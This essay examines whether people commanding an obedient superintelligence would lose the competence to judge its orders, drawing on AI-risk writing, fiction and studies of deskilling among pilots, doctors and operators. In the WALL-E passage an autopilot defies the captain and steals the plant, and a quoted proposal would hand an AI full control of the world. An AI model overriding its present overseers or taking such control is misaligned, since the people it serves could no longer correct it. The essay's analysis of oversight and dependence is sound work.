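# Erosion of commanders' competence when a superintelligence does all the work

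## What commanding an obedient superintelligence requires

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writing on its dangers considers a system that pursues its own aims. A smaller body of writing considers a system that does what people tell it to do, where the danger comes from the people's own limitations. If the system does all the work, the people commanding it have less and less occasion to learn how anything works. AI risk researchers use the term "enfeeblement" for humanity's loss of knowledge and self-reliance through dependence on machines. A narrower worry is that if a governing body commands the system permanently, replacing its members generation after generation, later members who never had to understand policy or engineering may be unable to tell a good order from a bad one.

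### The machine and its commanders

In June 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak described an obedient superintelligence in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay for the blog Windows on Theory. It follows the intent as well as the wording of its instructions and has no other goal. People can question it or inspect its internal reasoning and get a faithful account of what it did, observed and chose, in as much detail as they want. Barak holds that intelligence and obedience are independent, so a system able to work out fusion power could still be wholly obedient. He believes people can build such a machine, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay, and he expects ever better approximations but never a guarantee.

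This section treats the approximation as perfect. An obedient superintelligence is a machine that fits this assumption, and a commander is anyone whose orders it carries out, whether alone or as a member of a governing body. The assumption rules out sabotage, deceit and clumsy execution, so commanders are responsible for any failure that isn't due to bad luck. Barak pictures many companies and governments, each with such machines, in the first years or decades of the technology. This section instead considers a single governing body over an unlimited period.

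Barak lists dangers that would remain even if the technical problem were solved, including an arms race, a surveillance state and social upheaval. He mentions the commanders' own ability only in passing, when he asks for humans in the loop on high-stakes decisions and warns that they must not become "rubber stamps". He also points out that disobedient employees have sometimes protected everyone else. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a missile warning as a false alarm. An obedient superintelligence removes that protection. If asked about a foolish order, it will truthfully say that the order is foolish, but it will carry the order out if the commander insists.

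### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over how much decision-making people should hand over to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to such systems, and think that in many cases it should. The argument is that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical, and that the same would hold for curing diseases or averting disasters. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover.

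Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) covered the reply for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, which also reported Axios's statement that it stood by its story. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he rejects, from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some automation of this kind too. But if that permission were extended to every task, the result would be the scenario above, in which machines do all the work and people keep the right to decide.

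Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, uses the title of his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) as a name for a belief inside the industry that AI will inevitably come to run companies and governments. Ball detests the idea. In the Harvard lecture behind the essay, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than has occurred, had they known what today's systems can do. His point about speed is fair, but it is little evidence of where things will stand after several generations. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), counts Barak too among those who want humans to retain control, and complains that the companies disowning a handover have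 no worked-out alternative.

Most of the prominent commentators say that people should stay in charge, but the people in charge may not understand what they authorise. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five, ten or twenty years humans may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

### Doing the work and judging it

Judging an order means working out, before or after the machine carries it out, whether the order serves what the commander wants. From here on, "competence" means the knowledge and practised skill needed to make that judgment, not the skill needed to carry out the order. Someone can have one without the other, at least to some degree; for example, a patient may be able to tell that an operation helped without being able to perform one.

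AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must pick an adult to run it, with no good way to tell the loyal applicants from those who merely interview well. An obedient superintelligence is the loyal manager, so Cotra's problem disappears, but the child still has to say what the company should do.

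Suppose the commanders want to protect a river delta from flooding for a century. Several million people live there, in a port city, on farmland and in fishing villages along a marsh. The machine proposes building higher dikes and a movable barrier across the estuary, and deliberately flooding a stretch of farmland to keep the rest of the delta dry. The commanders must either approve the plan or veto it by withholding approval.

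The commanders first have to know what they want. "Protect the delta" might mean protecting the people, the land, the port's trade or the villages' way of life, and the plan gives up some of one to save another. The superintelligence can follow the commanders' intent only if they have one. It can report that most of the farmers would take compensation and that a fifth would refuse any sum, but the commanders have to judge how much that fifth should count.

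They also have to ask the right question. They ask whether the dikes will hold, and get a truthful yes. But dikes keep out the river's silt, and a delta tends to sink without it, so the plan may leave the residents' great-grandchildren living on lower ground. The commanders chose the figure of a hundred years themselves. A machine that reads intent well would presumably mention the sinking anyway, but a plan of this size has thousands of consequences, and something has to determine which ones the commanders hear about. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas Smith sees a danger here even when the machine's advice is reliably better than the official's. Systems that prepare the record can settle which questions come up before any officer exercises judgment, and a review of outcomes will not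 detect this.

Commanders must also be able to follow the machine's explanations. Suppose it reports that the dikes will withstand anything short of a flood with a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring in any given year. If the odds stay constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such flood within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, though a commander could easily take the report to mean a hundred years of safety. To lower that chance to about 1 per cent, the dikes would have to withstand anything short of a one-in-ten-thousand-year flood. A good explainer would put the 63 per cent on the first page. The commanders would then have to decide what the difference between 63 and 1 per cent is worth in money and flooded farmland, which they can't do without some grasp of probability.

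Commanders need to notice when something is off even if the superintelligence never lies or blunders, because the order itself can be flawed. Suppose its plan for a sea wall is strangely cheap because an earlier committee wrote a spending cap into a standing order for a different purpose. The machine kept to the cap and noted it in an annex. A commander who had built or paid for a sea wall would find the price odd and look for the reason, but one without that experience would just be pleased that it was low.

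The commanders can also still get rival advice. They can ask the machine for the best case against its own plan, and the fishing villages will volunteer their views. A serious alternative might be to move the port inland over sixty years instead of building the barrier. Which plan is better could depend on how fast the sea rises, which nobody may know, and on whether a certain loss now is preferable to a small chance of a very large one later. The machine can give the odds, but the commanders have to decide how to weigh the two losses.

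Finally, the people who approve a hundred-year plan will die before it ends. Someone must decide in year forty whether to raise the barrier, and in year seventy whether to allow houses on the marsh. The commanders therefore have to choose and train successors, and they can hardly recognize good judgment in a candidate if they have little idea what it looks like.

Judging the order afterwards is no easier. If dikes fail only in a one-in-a-hundred-year flood, the chance that no such flood comes in a thirty-year career is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, so most commanders who approved inadequate dikes would retire without seeing them fail.

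### Why people would stop learning

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), gave the best-known argument that abilities like these would wither in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He says that nothing about scientific curiosity is natural. Children who grow up alone in the wild don't speak, let alone write poetry or try to learn more physics. Culture produced those habits over thousands of years, and Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. (The figure is plausible as a rough order of magnitude, since something like a hundred billion humans have ever lived, and ten years of learning each would make a trillion.) They had to learn, because otherwise things would fall apart. Russell thinks grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because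 learning served a function, even though they look like love of learning for its own sake. If learning no longer served that function, the whole system might decay very rapidly unless people took steps to prevent it. He points to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" as a picture of the result.

How convincing this is depends on the claim about function. People do learn chess and dead languages when nothing depends on it, so some learning would surely survive. It is less clear that people would keep learning dike maintenance and public finance.

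Commanders can lose their competence without making a mistake at any step. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe enfeeblement as the sum of countless small decisions to delegate, each rational in isolation. By the end, people may have lost even the ability to recognise when a recommendation is inappropriate. Smith makes a similar argument about officials who defer to a better adviser, and concludes that urging them to change won't cure a dependence that sound decisions created.

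Specialists do not rank this danger among the most urgent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The paper describes overreliance as an emerging risk, but the experts did not judge it among the five most severe, which include weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. However, the experts were looking five years ahead, and a loss of competence that takes generations would barely show in that time.

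Russell is talking about the human race at large, and he mourns its loss of purpose and autonomy. Part of this worry shrinks for a governing body of, say, fifty people. They cost little to educate, and unlike the idle population Russell imagines, they still have a job and so a reason to learn. But every order passes through them. Today, an ignorant minister has to deal with civil servants and engineers who know better, whereas here nobody outside the governing body does the work either. The fifty must also recruit from a public that may have lost the purpose and autonomy Russell worries about. Robert Wiblin, the interview's host, asked how children who never expect to need a job would become informed enough to work out what they want AIs to do.

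Russell proposes building machines that serve people's long-run preferences. Such machines would therefore sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. An obedient superintelligence refuses only if its commanders have told it to, so they can protect their competence this way only if they foresee the need.

### How the loss would come about, and the case that it would not matter

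The first commanders will have run ministries or laboratories before the superintelligence took over the work, so they face skill decay, the weakening of a skill that someone no longer uses. Their successors will never have done such work and face non-formation, the failure to acquire a skill because the work that teaches it is gone. As younger members replace older ones, the commanding body can also lose tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and never fully write down, even if every manual survives. A body that picks its own members need not test them for anything, and almost anyone in office will look effective when a superintelligence does the work. The less the commanders know, the more they depend on advice they cannot check. The superintelligence's honesty makes that dependence far safer, but it gives them no way to tell whether they asked a sensible question.

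A good reply to this concern is that a truthful servant of vast ability makes it easy for a commander to be competent. A commander who doesn't know what to ask can ask it what a careful person would ask, and one who can't follow the explanation can have it again in smaller steps, for a month if necessary. AI Impacts offers a related counterargument, that people do not generally become disempowered by having software far superior to them. In the delta, asking "what are we missing?" would probably reveal the sinking land, the 63 per cent and the forgotten spending cap. It would help less with the farmers who refuse to sell. The reply also assumes that commanders bother to ask. They may not in the kind of institution Smith warns of, which demands justification only from those who depart from a recommendation, because approving one there takes no work.

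A bolder version holds that commanders would not need to be competent. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit", after which nobody would need to judge another order. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. The prompt raises a further problem for an obedient superintelligence. Alexander's AI presumably has values of its own, while Barak's has only its instructions and the intent behind them. Told to act "as you see fit", Barak's AI would have to rely on what its commanders want, which they had hoped not to have to work out.

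## Stories of societies that forgot how their machines worked

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, fiction writers described people who could no longer understand or direct their machines. Their stories suggest several ways people could lose this competence, and some fit an obedient superintelligence much better than others.

### Forster's Machine

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is the fullest account, and the one Stuart Russell cites. It is set in a distant future when nearly everyone lives alone in an underground room, and a worldwide system called the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. A Central Committee makes the rules and publishes a book of instructions for every contingency. Vashti, who gives lectures from her armchair, is content with this life, but her son Kuno is not.

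In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine's designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until nobody in the world understood "the monster as a whole". This happened even though the directions survived and everyone was good at their job. Efficiency rose every year, so a review of the workers' performance would have found nothing wrong.

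People also stop comparing their ideas with the world. The Central Committee abolishes the respirators that people need to visit the earth's surface, and few mind. People who lecture about the sea grumble at first, then find that a lecture compiled from older lectures is just as stimulating. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas. He wants them to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators, and he expects their descendants to understand it even better because the chain will be longer. The satire is broad, but the mechanism behind it is plausible. If people never have to act on what they know, they suffer no consequences from their errors and may as well prefer whichever account is the most elegant.

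Then gasping sighs begin to spoil Vashti's music, and the authorities refer her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which is responsible for the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. The Committee promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the Mending Committee refuses to answer. Meanwhile, a friend hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside their own head. Each knows of one symptom and has no way to find out how many others there are.

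In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people soon get used to the Machine's faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs that interrupt her music as part of the melody. People complain bitterly about mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater, then put up with them, then forget they were ever different. Only the failure of the beds, all over the world on the same day, causes lasting anger, because people can't adapt to going without sleep. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, itself needs mending. This truthful confession calms everybody down, and the lecturer on the French Revolution urges patience with an apparatus that has treated them so well.

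In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", as the light and air fail, the best anyone can do is ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. The communication system then stops without warning, and the people underground die.

### Rulers, geniuses, generals and a captain

Forster's Central Committee is no wiser than anyone else and merely announces changes that everybody was ready for. In H. G. Wells's earlier novel *The Time Machine* (1895), a ruling class loses its competence. An inventor travels to the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, pretty and easily tired people who do no work. He first supposes that humanity conquered nature and then grew feeble because it had nothing left to struggle against. He revises this theory when he discovers the Morlocks, who live underground among machines, make the Eloi's clothes and eat the Eloi. He decides that the Eloi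 descend from an aristocracy and the Morlocks from its labourers, and he compares the Eloi to the Carolingian kings, whose line had decayed into futility.

The traveller says that intelligence survives only where there is change and a need to respond to it. Even perfect machinery needs a little thought now and then, so the Morlocks kept more initiative than the Eloi, their former masters. Under an obedient superintelligence, nobody would be in the Morlocks' position. There would be no danger of an uprising by the people who do the work, but nobody would be left who knows how anything works. The timescale also differs, since Wells's two species diverge over 800,000 years, whereas a governing body might replace all its members within forty.

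In *Twilight*, Campbell (1934) describes people who are enormously intelligent but have no curiosity. A traveller arrives seven million years in the future and finds machines keeping whole cities spotless, some of them hundreds of thousands of years after the last inhabitants left. One of the few remaining people works out quintuple integrals in his head when the traveller asks him to, but they never ask anything themselves. They know that moving a certain lever produces a certain result, and they regard the city much as they would a mountain. Their ancestors' knowledge survives only in voice recordings, which nobody can follow because the language has changed so much. A governing body that chose its members by intelligence test would presumably admit all of these people.

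Commanders are the main characters of Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (1958). Earth is at war, computers design all the computers, and a lowly technician named Aub has rediscovered how to multiply on paper. When he announces that nine times seven is sixty-three, a congressman has to check the answer on a pocket computer. The congressman sensibly asks why Aub writes one digit underneath another, but Aub can't explain, and his superior suggests leaving the details to the mathematicians. These leaders can check things only by consulting another computer, which would be a decent way to catch a faulty computer but not to find out whether they have asked for the right calculation.

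In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), passengers on a spaceship have for centuries relied on machines for everything. An autopilot called Auto has steered the ship for all of its 700 years, according to Pixar, and the current captain, McCrea, leaves most of the ship's operations to it. A probe brings back a living plant from Earth, which means the passengers can go home. Auto has the plant stolen because the company that built the ship had wrongly concluded in 2110 that Earth was past saving and ordered its autopilots never to return.

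### Machines that break and machines that keep working

The catastrophe in Forster's "The Machine Stops" happens only because the machine breaks down. Otherwise, Vashti would have gone on lecturing for the rest of her life, ill-informed and fairly happy. The scenario of an obedient superintelligence assumes a machine that doesn't break down, or that repairs itself before anyone notices.

However, one part of the disaster didn't depend on the breakdown. The Central Committee abolished the respirators, and a perfect machine would have carried out that order too. The order seemed harmless to everyone whose opinion counted, because visits to the surface gave them no ideas. But it ended their last direct contact with the outside world, and when the air fails, people in the tunnels yell for respirators that no longer exist. A truthful superintelligence could have warned the committee of this risk,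 though people who thought direct observation vulgar might not have cared.

People can get used to faults even when nothing has broken down. A superintelligence could tell Vashti exactly how her music had changed since her youth, but by then she would have come to like the sighs in it, and she would still have to decide whether the change was for the worse.

The machines in the other stories keep working, so those stories are closer to the scenario. The Morlocks do turn on the Eloi, but they are people. In Campbell's story, machines maintain empty cities because nobody has ordered them to stop. Asimov's computers never give a wrong answer. Auto in *WALL-E* is also obedient, but it follows executives who died centuries ago instead of the captain in front of it. A superintelligence that followed its present commanders' intent would not steal the plant, and if they asked, it would tell them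 that Earth had recovered. It might still enforce an old rule that they didn't know about, like the forgotten spending cap on the sea wall.

### Whether anyone recovers

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Kuno regains a lost ability by practising. He walks up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired, and learns that "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot. He then exercises his arms every day until he can climb out through an old ventilation shaft. Forster evidently thought that one determined person could recover a good deal within a lifetime. But Kuno's society weeds out such people. It kills unusually strong infants at birth, and the committee refuses Kuno's request to become a father. A governing body that picks its own members could do something similar without violence by preferring candidates who don't make trouble. At the end, Kuno places his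 hope in people he says he has met living on the surface, outside the Machine.

Arithmetic is easy to recover in Asimov's version. Aub works out the method by rebuilding ancient computers as a hobby, and the congressman learns it in a week. Nobody had learned it sooner because nobody suspected there was anything to learn. This is encouraging for a body of fifty commanders with plenty of free time, but recovering the technique does not improve the leaders' judgment. The general in charge of the project cheerfully admits that he doesn't understand square roots. He wants to put men inside missiles because a man is more dispensable than a computer. Aub kills himself when he hears this. The general knows exactly what he wants, and learning arithmetic would not have changed his mind.

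In *Twilight* the people can't recover by themselves, because an earlier generation switched off the machines that could think and no one remembers how to start them. The traveller can restart them only because he knows an ancestor of the local language and can decipher some old records. He then orders the machines to build a new machine with the curiosity that humans have lost.

*WALL-E* is the most hopeful of the five. McCrea gets curious about a smear of soil and asks the ship's computer what it is. The answer leads him to keep asking questions about Earth. In the climax, according to Shmoop's *WALL-E Scene 23 Summary*, he gets to his feet, wrestles with Auto and flips its switch from autopilot to manual. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *WALL-E* entry calls him a figurehead who learns how to lead, though it credits the victory mostly to the robots and considers the humans incidental.

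The captain's education in *WALL-E* is close to what optimists about a truthful superintelligence have in mind. But he asked nothing until something unexpected arrived from outside, and he also needed a manual switch that the builders had left. Campbell's story and *WALL-E* give different answers to whether people who have never needed to wonder about anything would start. Neither can settle the question, because the writers chose the answer.

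### What a story can show

Some readers treat these stories as forecasts. An essay in UnHerd, for example, calls *The Machine Stops* a "chilling prophecy" of present-day decay. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from stories generalisation from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says this is a mistake because writers have "invented and selected" the material to write fiction.

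Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argues that even a careful novelist isn't forecasting, because a story can't contain a probability distribution. A forecaster can admit to not knowing, or give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20, but a novelist has to pick a single path and fill it with detail, and every added detail makes the whole less likely. Suppose Forster's ending needs six things to happen: knowledge divides, people stop observing, complaints achieve nothing, the repair system fails, people get used to the faults, and nobody relearns enough in time. If each had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it (a made-up and generous figure), the chance of all six would be 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent, though the ending feels much more likely than that while one is reading the story.

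Yudkowsky also objects that starting from a film skips most of the work of thinking about the future, which is narrowing a vast range of possibilities to the few worth examining. People reason from the film as though it were a historical example, even though they don't believe it happened. Yudkowsky admits that he once did this himself, when he indignantly defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the character had lost most of his hardware.

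The agreement of five works on the general direction is very weak evidence that real societies would follow it. Hardly anyone writes about commanders who give sensible orders for a thousand years, because that story would have no plot. The writers also read one another. Forster, for example, later described his story as a reaction to one of Wells's imagined heavens.

In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) replies to Yudkowsky that fiction can supply insight even where it supplies hardly any evidence, which is a reason to take the stories seriously anyway. Dai mainly uses "insight" to mean a hypothesis that someone had never considered but should have given a non-negligible probability from the start. People need such insight because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they haven't already thought of every hypothesis. Forster's suggestion that a society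 could keep all its manuals and still lose its understanding, for example, is not obvious. A commenter on the post compares fiction to thought experiments in physics, which nobody has carried out but which help show what a theory implies.

The comparison with thought experiments is fair up to a point. A good thought experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, while Forster changes dozens, including solitary living and the killing of strong infants. Readers have to separate the effects of these changes themselves, as with the breakdown and the respirators above. Stories can also make an incoherent idea feel coherent. Campbell's geniuses are hard to believe in because quintuple integration takes years of study, which people with no curiosity would be unlikely to do. So a story can sometimes show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but it can't show more than that.

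Another commenter on Dai's post objects that a sane world would get its ideas about the future from serious analysis rather than from entertaining plots. This seems right as an ideal, but novelists took up the subject first, and their guesses about practice, curiosity and second-hand knowledge are specific enough to compare with what has happened to real people who handed work over to machines.

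## How people lose skills, or never gain them, when a machine does the work

Machines took over much of the work of running chemical plants and flying airliners decades ago, and the people who stayed to monitor them faced an early version of the commanders' problem. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why their position was awkward. It discusses how people who once did the work lose their skills and, more briefly, how people who never did it never gain them.

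### Bainbridge's ironies

An engineer who thinks human operators are slow and unreliable will automate as much of a plant as possible. The operators keep whatever tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practised skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching the machine may have become a beginner again. And operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

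Operators also have to diagnose the fault, which takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge gives two reasons why this knowledge suffers. People efficiently retrieve only what they use often (her example is a subject the reader once passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since). This kind of knowledge also develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. Operators who learn it in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it for long. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

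People are also not very good at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log so that they would stay attentive, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

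She also calls checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the operator. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person does. If it takes more factors into account, faster and more precisely, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. It is unclear what standard the operator should use, since the company may have bought the computer precisely because human judgment wasn't good enough. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice dealing with everyday problems.

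Much of this no longer applies under an obedient superintelligence. It never hands back the controls in an emergency, and nobody has to monitor it for breakdowns. Bainbridge also observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time, and a governing body considering a hundred-year flood plan has plenty. The "impossible task" also becomes somewhat more possible, because commanders don't have to check the machine's engineering. They only have to check whether the plan serves what they want, and they have some authority on that question.

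The problem she describes with knowledge is harder to avoid. If people come to understand a system only by acting on it and seeing the results, commanders who never act will have a classroom understanding at best. She also speculates that a display so clear that operators needn't think about it may teach them little, because people remember information better the more they have had to process its meaning. Even if a superintelligence could explain anything in small enough steps, its explanations might teach commanders little for the same reason.

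### How quickly unused skills fade

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from the logic of the job, but psychologists have also measured how much skill people lose when they stop practising. The best-known summary is a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they collected 189 results from 53 articles in which researchers tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average.

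People who waited less than a day had lost almost nothing (0.01 of a standard deviation), while those who waited more than a year had lost 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that larger loss would put the average person below about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 against 0.75. Tasks scored for accuracy showed a loss of 1.02 and tasks scored for speed only 0.33, though Tatel doubts that the two are comparable. These results are worrying for commanders, whose competence is almost entirely mental and depends much more on accuracy than on speed.

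The figure of 1.40 for gaps of more than a year is unreliable, however, because it rests on roughly four results. Only 2 per cent of the results came from gaps that long, while about half came from gaps of a week or less. A later meta-analysis, Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), found less decay. It covered only the kinds of training that organisations use, and the average loss across its 111 effects was 0.38. Losses after gaps of more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and didn't grow steadily with the length of the gap.

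*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is the largest collection so far, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgical procedures. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained from training after about six and a half months when tests measured accuracy, and after about thirteen months when they measured speed. Accuracy fell by 0.08 of a standard deviation for every additional month. Decay must slow down at some point, because at that rate a twenty-year term of office would produce an absurd loss of 19 standard deviations. For an ageing commander, the most useful thing to know would be where the decline levels off, but there are few data on gaps in practice that long.

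Some very old and very small experiments suggest that much of a skill survives years without practice. Tatel describes a psychologist named Swift who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another early researcher practised typing daily for five months and tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. After a break, the people in these early studies usually started below their old level but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Typing is very different from public finance, but if judgment behaves at all similarly, commanders who once ran ministries could recover much of what they had lost, provided they noticed the loss and wanted to.

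### Pilots who lost track of the flight

Airline pilots are a better comparison than typists, because they remain in charge of a machine that does most of the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next.

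The 16 pilots' hand-flying had held up well. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer) turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments. They made more speed and altitude errors than the autopilot, which Casner and colleagues describe as a degree of rustiness.

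Navigation went much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon early in their careers, but none had kept it up. Fifteen still remembered how to tune the equipment and find the beacon. The trouble came afterwards, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

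Casner and colleagues also secretly broke some instruments and disabled the warnings that would normally have announced the faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots, who were very experienced, remarked that something was wrong. The five who didn't compare it with the other, working altimeters in the cockpit all drifted from their assigned altitude. With a faulty heading indicator, 15 pilots noticed a problem but only nine worked out what it was. A commander who finds the price of a sea wall suspiciously low is in much the same position, because noticing something odd does no good unless the commander follows it up.

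Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may lose their mental skills unless they follow along while the automation works. If so, commanders who follow a superintelligence's work closely might keep their skills. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also arise because weaker pilots daydream more. The team also didn't test these pilots before they got used to automation, so it inferred the decay from the training the pilots remembered having.

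An older experiment, which the paper cites, supports this inference. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. They had kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation had deteriorated significantly. American regulations similarly let pilots fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but let them fly by instruments only if they have done so within the past six months.

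### Doctors after three months with AI

Most of the evidence from modern AI comes from medicine and programming. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and the usual measure of their skill at this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

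In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after doctors began using an AI system. ("Deskilling" means losing a skill because a machine or another person now does the work.) In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the system was off, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

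The study is observational, and something other than AI could have caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and they had no comparable centres that went without AI throughout. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower in the later period. Adenomas per examination also fell, but chance could explain that drop, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

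Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, raises further doubts. It isn't clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. The researchers also didn't report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while drawing the instrument back out. Withdrawal time could affect the result considerably. If doctors hurried on the days without AI, that alone might account for the drop.

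Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors may have searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the marker. That is likelier than a doctor with decades of practice forgetting in three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was running. Such a habit might disappear after a week without the machine, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on that.

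The doctors performed worse only when the machine was off. With it on, adenoma detection usually improves, by about 8 percentage points in the 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. An obedient superintelligence is never off, so a commander who had lost skill would miss only what the machine can't find for anyone.

In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured worry rather than actual loss of skill, and people are not always good judges of their own decline.

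### Ten minutes of help

An effect that appears within ten minutes must come from something other than forgetting, because nobody forgets how to subtract fractions that quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone tried 15 fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

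People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of those three problems, against 73 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20 per cent against 11. But the comparison was uneven, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could solve that many by copying its answers. Going by the group sizes, the exclusions removed about 25 per cent of the people who worked alone and only 3 per cent of those with AI, which left a larger share of weak participants in the AI group.

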